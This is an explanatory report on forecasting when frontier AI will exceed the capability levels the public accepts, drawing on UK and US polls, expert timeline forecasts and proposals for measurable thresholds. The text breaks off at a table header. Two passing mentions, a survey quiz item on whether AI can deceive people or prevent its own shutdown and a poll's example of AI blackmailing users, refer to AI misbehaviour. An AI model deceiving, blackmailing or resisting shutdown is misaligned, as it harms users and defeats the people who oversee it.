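# Forecasting when general-purpose AI will exceed the level of capability people accept

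## What is being forecast: an acceptable level, a capability path and a crossing date

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can carry out many kinds of task, such as holding a conversation, writing software, summarising a document or producing an image. Large language models such as GPT-5 are the best-known kind. Developers also use these models to build agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision by using a web browser or other software. The systems have improved quickly, and people's comfort with them depends on how capable they are. In a December 2023 YouGov poll of 2,082 adults in Great Britain, 47% were comfortable with an AI less intelligent than the average person, 37% with one of human-level intelligence and 26% with one more intelligent than that.

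People were less comfortable with AI at each higher level of ability, and AI systems keep becoming more capable. The most capable systems will therefore at some point exceed the level a given person is comfortable with, unless they already have. Forecasting when this happens requires estimating both that person's level and how fast the systems are improving.

### Defining the crossing date

The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, and C(t) stands for the frontier's capability at time t. A person's acceptable level, A, is the highest level of AI capability that the person says they are comfortable with. The crossing date T is the first date on which the frontier exceeds that level:

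T = the first t at which C(t) > A

"In existence" includes systems that a company has built but not released. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know little about the systems AI companies run only internally. The frontier can therefore cross a person's acceptable level inside a company well before that person could find out.

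A differs from person to person because people have different hopes and fears about AI. Half of the Britons in the 2023 poll expected human-level AI to be good for businesses and 57% expected it to be bad for workers, so a business owner and an employee might reasonably accept different levels. A also varies with politics, at least in the United States. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

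Each person i therefore has their own level Aᵢ and their own crossing date Tᵢ, so the forecast for a whole population is a curve, S(t), the share of people whose level lies below C(t). Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people have levels of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on some scale, and that the frontier stands at 45 and gains 10 points a year. It has already passed four people's levels, and it will pass the fifth in six months and one more each year after that. If the remaining six people instead all had a level of 60, the frontier would pass none of them for a year and a half and then all six at once. The shape of the curve depends on both how people's levels are spread and how fast AI improves.

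A person's acceptable level, Aᵢ, can also change. Concern about AI rose quickly in 2026, according to the title of the YouGov article, and rising concern could lower Aᵢ, while familiarity might raise it. Someone whose level the frontier passed in 2026 might therefore be at ease with the same systems in 2028. So the share of people whose level the frontier exceeds on a given day can shrink, even though the share who have ever had a crossing can only grow.

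For some people the crossing date has already passed. They include anyone who was uneasy in 2023 even about AI less intelligent than the average person. They also include anyone whose limit was AI that could pass professional exams, since Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in subjects from chemistry to law. These people's crossing dates can be found without a forecast, by measuring what leading systems can do now, what they could do in earlier years, and the level each person accepts.

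People also disagree about how capable frontier AI already is. YouGov (2024) found that 14% of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent than people, while 44% thought it was likely to become so eventually. So two people who accept the same level of capability can disagree about whether AI has exceeded it. The crossing date as defined here depends on the frontier's actual capability, and a person may notice the crossing late or believe it has happened when it has not.

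### Capability, deployment, impact and risk

Capability is what a system can do when given a task and suitable tools. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers may have trained a model on the test questions, which inflates its score. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in real work. The same model can also do better when allowed more computation before answering, so a measurement of C(t) should state how much the testers allowed.

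Treating C(t) as one number is a simplification, because AI capability is uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call it. In late 2025 the best systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. It is more accurate to treat capability as a list of abilities, with each person having a limit for each ability they care about. The crossing date is then the first date on which the best systems exceed any of those limits. If one person worries about AI that can break into computer systems and another worries about household robots, their crossing dates may be years apart, even if both would describe their limit as "human-level".

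Deployment means making a system available for real use, and it often trails capability by years. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. By contrast, they report that medical systems that diagnose as well as humans in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and doctor training. A frontier system could therefore exceed the level of capability most patients would accept from a machine long before any patient encounters it.

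Impact is what changes in society as a result, such as jobs, schooling, friendships and the sense of having something useful to do. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 64% of US adults surveyed chose the statement that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, rather than an opposing statement. That is a judgement about a future society, which depends on how employers and governments behave as well as on what the systems can do.

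Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use by people, malfunctions of the systems, and systemic effects of wide adoption. Risk can change even when capability doesn't. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes it no more capable, but other people can then remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Public worry partly follows the same distinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, read the results as showing much more worry about people using AI to harm others.

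If capability, C(t), stopped rising tomorrow, AI progress would cause no further crossings, but companies could keep deploying existing systems for a decade, with growing effects on work. A person who answers a poll with those effects in mind has not named a capability level, so a forecast of C(t) cannot be used to date a crossing for that answer.

### Users and the public, level and pace

Widespread use of a technology does not necessarily show that its capability is within the level people accept. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and that most described their own experience in generally positive terms.

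The same survey offers evidence against treating use as acceptance. Among users, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on the systems for answers. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise found high concern alongside regular use, including for questions about health and household budgets. People use products they have misgivings about because the products are convenient or because an employer or school expects it. Their use is also weak evidence of how they would regard the most capable system in existence, or the one after that, because they are using released products.

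About a third of adults do not use general-purpose AI weekly, so a survey of weekly users alone would miss the people most likely to have low acceptable levels. How much lower their levels are would have to be measured. An estimate of the public's acceptable level therefore has to come from a sample of all adults.

Much polling measures general mood or something else other than an acceptable level of capability. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, although the numbers varied considerably with the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Someone who is more concerned than excited may have a high acceptable level,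 a low one, or none they could state.

Other questions are about the pace of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

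A complaint about pace concerns the slope of C(t), while a complaint about level concerns its height, and the two call for different remedies. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal for the major powers to agree to a verified slowdown, so that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. A supporter of that plan could eventually accept a very high level, given time for safety work and for governments to catch up. Someone whose acceptable level is today's AI would gain only a later crossing date. The AP-NORC figure does not distinguish between these two groups, so 64% cannot be read as the share of Americans whose acceptable level the frontier has passed.

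### Reading a probabilistic forecast

Nobody knows C(t) for future dates, so a serious forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of crossing dates, usually summarized as percentiles. The 10th-percentile date is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the crossing has happened. By the 50th-percentile date, the median forecast, the crossing is as likely as not to have happened. At the 90th-percentile date, there is still a 10% chance that it will happen later or never.

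Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published such forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written in August 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
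|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are lopsided, with the 10th percentile two years and seven months before the median and the 90th more than forty years after it. Forecasts of this sort generally have a long tail to the right, because the event cannot happen before today but progress might stall for decades. The most likely year is therefore earlier than the median. To avoid confusion between the two, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

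The table also shows that a median alone conveys little about a forecast. Halstead's and Lifland's medians are a year apart, but their 90th percentiles are about twenty years apart. The gap between the 90th percentiles is what matters to someone planning around the late dates.

Median forecasts can also change quickly. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The forecast changed mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically.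 Such a large shift suggests treating any one median as provisional, though it does not prove the earlier forecast unreasonable, since that forecast had allowed for early dates.

A crossing-date forecast is of little use unless it specifies whether its percentage is a share of people or a probability. For example, "40% by 2028" could mean that the frontier will have passed the acceptable level of 40% of people by then, or that there is a 40% chance it will have passed the level of one particular person or of a majority. The share comes from the spread of A across people, and the probability comes from uncertainty about C(t).

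Most published forecasts of C(t) are also conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and that some had been assuming the latter. They settled on forecasts that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Their November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

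That assumption was politically contested by the autumn of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that even leaders of the companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to supply the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date if nobody slows down, and a reader thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would reduce that chance to 10%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%, so the reader's median date is later than the forecaster's. Capability, C(t), may also depend partly on the acceptable level, A, because if enough people find that AI has passed the level they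 accept, they may press governments to slow it.

### Evidence on the level and on the path

Surveys give the most direct evidence about the acceptable level, A, but written thresholds are also relevant. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A company's threshold reflects what its staff think calls for extra protection, which may differ from what the public would accept.

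The evidence on C(t) is more plentiful and more technical. Some of it concerns inputs, above all training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations. Theories of growth relate such inputs to capability. Benchmark trends track the resulting capability, and measurements inside AI companies indicate how much AI is speeding up the research that leads to newer models. Simulation models combine several of these quantities, and expert forecasts add judgement about what the models leave out.

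Survey respondents answer in phrases like "more intelligent than the average person", while forecasters work in benchmark points, operations and hours of human labour. To compare a survey answer with a trend line, we first have to translate one into the terms of the other.

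## Surveys of how capable people want AI to be

Only a few pollsters have asked how people feel about AI at a stated level of capability.

### Comfort at three levels of intelligence

The British poll from December 2023 comes closest to measuring the level of capability people accept. YouGov wrote the questions itself and asked them online of a nationally representative sample between 1 and 4 December. Respondents said whether they were comfortable or uncomfortable with AI at each of three levels of capability. Net comfort is the percentage who were comfortable minus the percentage who were uncomfortable.

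| AI compared with the average person | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | No view | Net comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 47% | 38% | 15% | +9 |
| Human-level | 37% | 50% | 13% | −13 |
| More intelligent | 26% | 60% | 14% | −34 |

Net comfort fell by 22 points between the first level and the second, from 9 to −13. If the decline was steady, net comfort would have reached zero about two-fifths of the way between them. That point can't be matched to a particular system, because the three levels are only ranked and nobody knows how far apart respondents imagined them.

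In 2023, a majority of the British public was not comfortable with any of the levels of AI intelligence YouGov asked about. If acceptance requires a comfortable majority, the acceptable level was below all of them. If it requires only that more people are comfortable than uncomfortable, the public accepted AI less intelligent than the average person but not human-level AI.

If anyone comfortable with one level of AI is also comfortable with every lower level, the same figures can be used to estimate roughly the highest level each person accepts. About 26% of Britons accepted AI more intelligent than the average person, 11% (37 − 26) accepted human-level AI but nothing more intelligent, and 10% (47 − 37) accepted only AI below human level. The remaining 53% were either uncomfortable with all three levels or had no view even on the lowest.

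The assumption could easily be wrong for some people. Someone might be uneasy about a less capable AI because it makes mistakes, and prefer a more capable one. YouGov's published totals for each question don't show how any one person answered all three, so without the assumption, the share who accepted human-level AI but nothing beyond it could be anywhere from 11% to 37%.

The top category is also very broad. Roughly half of all people are more intelligent than average, so the category includes both an AI comparable to a good university student and one that could outthink every scientist alive. The 26% who were comfortable with it could have had very different limits. YouGov's article put ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney in the lowest category, on the grounds that they did a narrow range of tasks. That description doesn't fit models that match experts on professional exams, so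 someone who was comfortable with the AI of 2023 may not be comfortable with its successors.

Nobody appears to have repeated the three questions since, so the poll is best treated as historical. The closest later British results cover only the top of the scale. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), an article from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, reported that 21% of UK adults in 2024 thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reported a later YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, in which 60% favoured banning "smarter-than-human" models. The share uncomfortable with such AI in 2023 was also 60%, but people can be uncomfortable with something without wanting it banned.

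### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The most detailed American results appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit, led the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its polling firm, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published the full results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

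Respondents first read a description of each kind of AI. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing illness or running a research project from start to finish. Superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI. Both definitions are much narrower than YouGov's "more intelligent than the average person", and even expert-level AI is well above that level.

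In the headline result, 64% of adults were "not bought in" to superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's full report shows that this includes 30% who never want it, which leaves about 34% who don't want it until it is proven safe. The institute's web summary correctly combines the two groups in its highlights, but a later sentence mistakenly applies the 64% only to people who want proof of safety first.

| Opinion on development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
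|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |

"Bought in" covers people who would leave development to normal business processes or have it happen as fast as possible. The firm's executive summary puts this group at just under 10% for expert-level AI, but its detailed tables put it at 17%. The figures for the larger categories are more consistent. Total opposition under current conditions rose only from 57% for expert-level AI to 64% for superhuman AI, but the share who said never almost doubled.

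For the 34% who gave a conditional answer, the acceptable level of capability depends on safety evidence. It is below superhuman AI until someone shows such AI to be safe, and could be at or above it afterwards. Superhuman AI would therefore exceed the level accepted by 30% of adults if it arrived with safety evidence that these people accepted, and the level accepted by 64% if it arrived without such evidence. For expert-level AI, the corresponding range is 17% to 57%. Both ranges leave out people with ambiguous views and are far wider than the survey's sampling error of about two points.

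It is unclear whose evidence would satisfy people who would accept more capable AI only if it were shown to be safe. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers and international bodies were the most trusted, but one in five adults trusted nobody, and people opposed to AI development were the most likely to say so. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A company's assurance that its system was safe would therefore probably change few conditional answers.

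### Support for a ban

Other surveys have asked whether people support bans without offering a conditional answer. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards digital minds, runs a survey of US adults called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023, 63% supported banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. The institute deliberately left terms like "artificial general intelligence" undefined to record how people understood them, so those who supported a ban may have had different ideas of what "smarter than humans" meant.

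The institute has run AIMS again since then, but it has most closely tracked support for a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pain. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that this support was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The rise may reflect growing opposition to advanced AI in general, although a sentient system need not be very capable. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another survey wave in 2025 but gives no new figure for smarter-than-human AI.

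*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more recent survey by the polling firm that worked for the Future of Life Institute. At the end of September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey described as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is lower than the 64% found a year earlier, but it's hard to tell whether opinion softened, because the earlier survey covered all adults and asked a different question.

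Taken at face value, the surveys show that opposition to AI beyond human level has stayed between 58% and 64% in two countries over almost three years. That range is narrow partly by luck, because the surveys measured different things: discomfort, support for a ban, opposition to companies, and a mixture of "never" and "not yet".

### The pace of development

Questions about pace are much more common, and several pollsters have given respondents nearly the same answer choices. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 adults. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people online. The table compares their results with the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported and the AIMS figures from 2023.

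| Source | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Labow | September 2026 | 64% | 25% | 8% | – |

Two further polls fall in or near this range. TechRadar reported a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which 71% of Americans thought AI development was too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that about six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI, rather than its development, was moving too quickly. Very few people in any of these polls wanted faster progress. The increase from 49% in 2023 to around 60% in 2026 probably reflects a real change in opinion, but the figures come from different pollsters, so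 the change could be a few points smaller or larger.

Many people who think AI is moving too fast don't object to its direction. In the Blue Rose survey, 57% thought AI was moving too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% were pessimistic. The Quinnipiac University Poll distinguished objections to pace from objections to direction by offering four options. Thirty percent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, similarly summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

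AI researchers are more evenly split. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by the research group AI Impacts, they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but 70% wanted more research on minimising the risks of AI, as the Sentience Institute notes. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that 66% of researchers disagreed with government bans on AI that has subjective experience, compared with 41% of the public. The forecast date for AI exceeding the accepted level would therefore probably be later if it were based on researchers' views rather than the public's, although neither survey asked researchers to name a level they would accept.

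### Whether familiarity raises the acceptable level

People often get used to technologies that alarmed them at first. If that were happening with AI, the level of capability people accept would rise as AI improved, and in some cases AI might never exceed it. No survey has tracked this level over time, so the evidence has to come from questions about how people feel about AI.

The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 38% in December 2022. By the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had risen to 52%. It has hardly moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

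AI improved enormously over the three years in which concern stayed flat. If people had fixed levels of capability they would accept and became concerned once the most advanced AI passed them, concern should have kept rising. The survey data fit two explanations. The levels people accept may have risen about as fast as the technology, or most people may not follow advanced AI closely enough for its progress to affect their answers, and the 2023 jump in concern came from the publicity around ChatGPT.

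The flat total also combines large changes in opposite directions. In the Pew Research Center's figures, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Younger adults use AI more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over. Concern has therefore risen in the group with the most experience of AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply got used to AI by using it.

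Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, which suggested people were getting used to AI, but rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it reached 47%, up from 27% two years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that, in Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. It was 53% that September.

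Surveys that compare users with non-users at a single time show a weaker pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* found that in the summer of 2026, 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users thought there was too little regulation of AI. Each group had only a few hundred people, so the eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users is not much larger than sampling error. Bryson Gillette found a clearer difference at the extremes, with 42% of those bought in to superhuman AI using AI tools daily.

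Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, but people who are already comfortable with AI are also more likely to use it, so it's hard to know which way the causation runs. Trends over time are better evidence because use rose across the whole population, and they show little sign that familiarity raises the level of capability people accept. They do suggest that acceptance can move by about ten points within a year or two, at least within an age group, so holding everyone's level fixed until 2030 in a forecast is a strong assumption.

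### Rising use alongside unease

The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans are using AI more while their views of it have become more negative. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, though the question had changed slightly. About a quarter used them every day.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, on the theory that actions are more reliable than words. By that standard, the growth in AI use would suggest that most people's stated unease is shallow and that they would accept more capable AI than the surveys indicate. This argument has some merit. Complaining to a pollster requires no sacrifice, unlike giving up a useful tool, and 30% of all US adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, while only 5% said chatbots hurt it.

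The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. In the Pew survey, 49% used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must be in both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Someone who would prefer a world with less capable AI can still sensibly use what exists, because one person's decision to stop would not noticeably affect how capable frontier AI becomes and might put that person at a disadvantage at work, where 38% of employed adults already use chatbots.

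In the Pew survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. So most adults don't use chatbots for some tasks that current systems can already do, although this could reflect lack of interest as well as discomfort. Acceptance also seems to depend on whether people control the decision, even when the capability is the same. The ITIF article reported that 65% of UK adults supported AI diagnosis if patients could choose whether to have it, but opposed making it mandatory.

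Despite their faults, survey answers are better evidence of the level of AI capability people accept than ordinary usage figures are. Behaviour would be more informative if people regularly chose between AI systems of different ability for the same task at the same price, since deliberately picking the weaker system would reveal a limit, but ordinary usage figures don't record such choices.

### How far to trust the answers

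Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), in its review of research on human surveys, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked if they supported it, but 37% opposed it when asked if they opposed it. These add up to 108%, which suggests that at least 8% of people would have agreed with either version. If 10 points of the 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI came from this bias, real support would be about 53%, still a narrow majority.

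The answers a survey offers have a larger effect on its results. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked US adults to rate each approach separately, from strong support to strong opposition, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. A year later, only 30% chose to stop development when Quinnipiac's question also offered the option of slowing it down. Opinion might have changed in between, but no other measure moved nearly as much. Similarly, about 60% back a ban on AI beyond human level when the question has no conditional answer, but 30% say "never" when they can say "only once it is safe". Much of the apparent support for a ban therefore comes from people who would accept the technology once it was safe.

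Respondents to the 2025 survey also seem to have supported several policies without choosing between them. The three most popular approaches to AI development were heavy regulation, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that for software. Bryson Gillette found all three more popular than a pause. Many people must have backed both the pharmaceutical and software approaches, even though medicines go through years of trials before sale and most software goes through none, which suggests they were endorsing regulation in general.

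Small changes in wording also matter. In the 2024 AIMS survey, two-thirds of Americans supported a ban on "sentient" AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, only 31% of the public agreed with banning AI that has "subjective experience", which means nearly the same thing, although 66% agreed that governments should regulate it immediately. Some of the gap may come from the samples. Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to a nationally representative sample and to users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for academic studies. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the national sample and 57% in the Prolific sample, even though the Prolific sample matched the census on age and sex. The Prolific users had more experience with AI and were better educated, but adjusting for such differences did not explain most of the gaps in attitudes between the samples.

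Groups that campaign on AI paid for several of these polls, which is a reason to suspect the wording. Demand Progress, a US advocacy group, asked whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. It also asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76% said yes (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

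Pollsters that are not advocacy groups have found much the same. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Media organisations can write lopsided questions too. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten chose careful development. The format of the question affects the results more than the sponsor does, although an advocacy group can still influence the public record by choosing which questions to ask and which results to publicise.

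Respondents' lack of knowledge is a more basic problem, because people may invent an opinion when asked about something they have never considered. In the 2024 results that ITIF summarised, 40% of UK adults did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. To see whether lack of knowledge explains the opposition, Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and grouped them by score. Opposition to superhuman AI under current conditions was 72% among high scorers, 64% among moderate scorers and 49% among low scorers. Since better-informed people were more opposed, educating the public might not raise the level of capability people accept.

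That result should be interpreted cautiously, because the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who had read alarming news about AI were therefore likely to score well. People who described themselves as experts, unlike those who scored well on the test, were more open to rapid development.

Even informed respondents may have different systems in mind when they hear the same phrase. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US citizens to compare AI with humans. On questions needing factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% better and 37% worse. Frequent users rated AI more highly on all three. A question about "human-level AI" therefore describes existing products to some Americans and future ones to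 others.

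## Turning discomfort into a measurable threshold

Nobody can score a forecast of when AI will be "more intelligent than the average human", because two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it has happened. One might point to its exam results and the other to a form it filled in wrongly. People in the industry use equally loose phrases. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. With 2026 nearly over, a defender and a critic of that prediction could both think they were right, since neither "broadly" nor "almost all" is defined by a number.

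The same words can also mean different things. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond uses "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions. The American voters who opposed superintelligence in September 2026 had read a description of it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Some of them might not object to the agents Hammond describes.

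### From a phrase to a test

To turn a phrase into a milestone, somebody has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the AI with, how often it must succeed, how much it may cost, and who will judge the result.

To set a measurable threshold, forecasters first have to define "intelligence" as a list of tasks. Exam questions, unfamiliar puzzles and a day's office work are all reasonable choices, but the best systems of 2026 do much better on some of these than on others.

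A threshold based on human performance depends on which people the AI is compared with. The average adult can't prepare a company's accounts, so an AI that beats the average adult at accounting may still be a poor accountant. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a simulation of AI progress, defines its "median professional" in a footnote as the median person we would get if everyone who took the SATs, the US college-entrance tests, had trained for the job. Without a rule like this, the threshold would depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are.

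The required success rate matters most for long tasks. Physics professor Anthony Aguirre does the arithmetic in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, an AI that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). To complete it 80% of the time, the AI would need 98.9% reliability at each step, which means cutting its error rate by almost two-thirds.

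ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, best illustrates why cost and test conditions matter. An average untrained person can solve all of the puzzles, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), so the test suits the pollsters' phrase unusually well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. A harness is the software around a model, which in this case let it carry notes forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. If the milestone were 90%, the model would have reached it only with OpenAI's harness. A usable definition therefore has to fix the harness and the budget before anyone runs the test.

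A judge is necessary because careful wording doesn't remove all disagreement. METR (2025) worked with other experts to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress for a forecasting survey, but still saw signs in the written answers that some participants had understood it differently.

After these choices, "more intelligent than the average person" might be defined as a system that beats the median of 500 adults on at least 80% of 200 everyday mental tasks, with a fixed harness, at no more than a human's wage, and as judged by an independent laboratory. Many people would say they meant something else, but they could identify which part was wrong, and a forecaster could predict when a system would meet the definition.

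### Milestones that forecasters use

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records, selected for that reason). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the table below summarises. The definition compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers start using AI. The AI must be commercially available, so a system that a company keeps to itself wouldn't count, although it would be part of the frontier. Forecasters predict when more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists.

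Even this article's wording is inconsistent. A footnote describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones such as the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher must do all of a company's coding and match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists at "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

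| Phrase or milestone | Tasks | Human comparison | Resources allowed |
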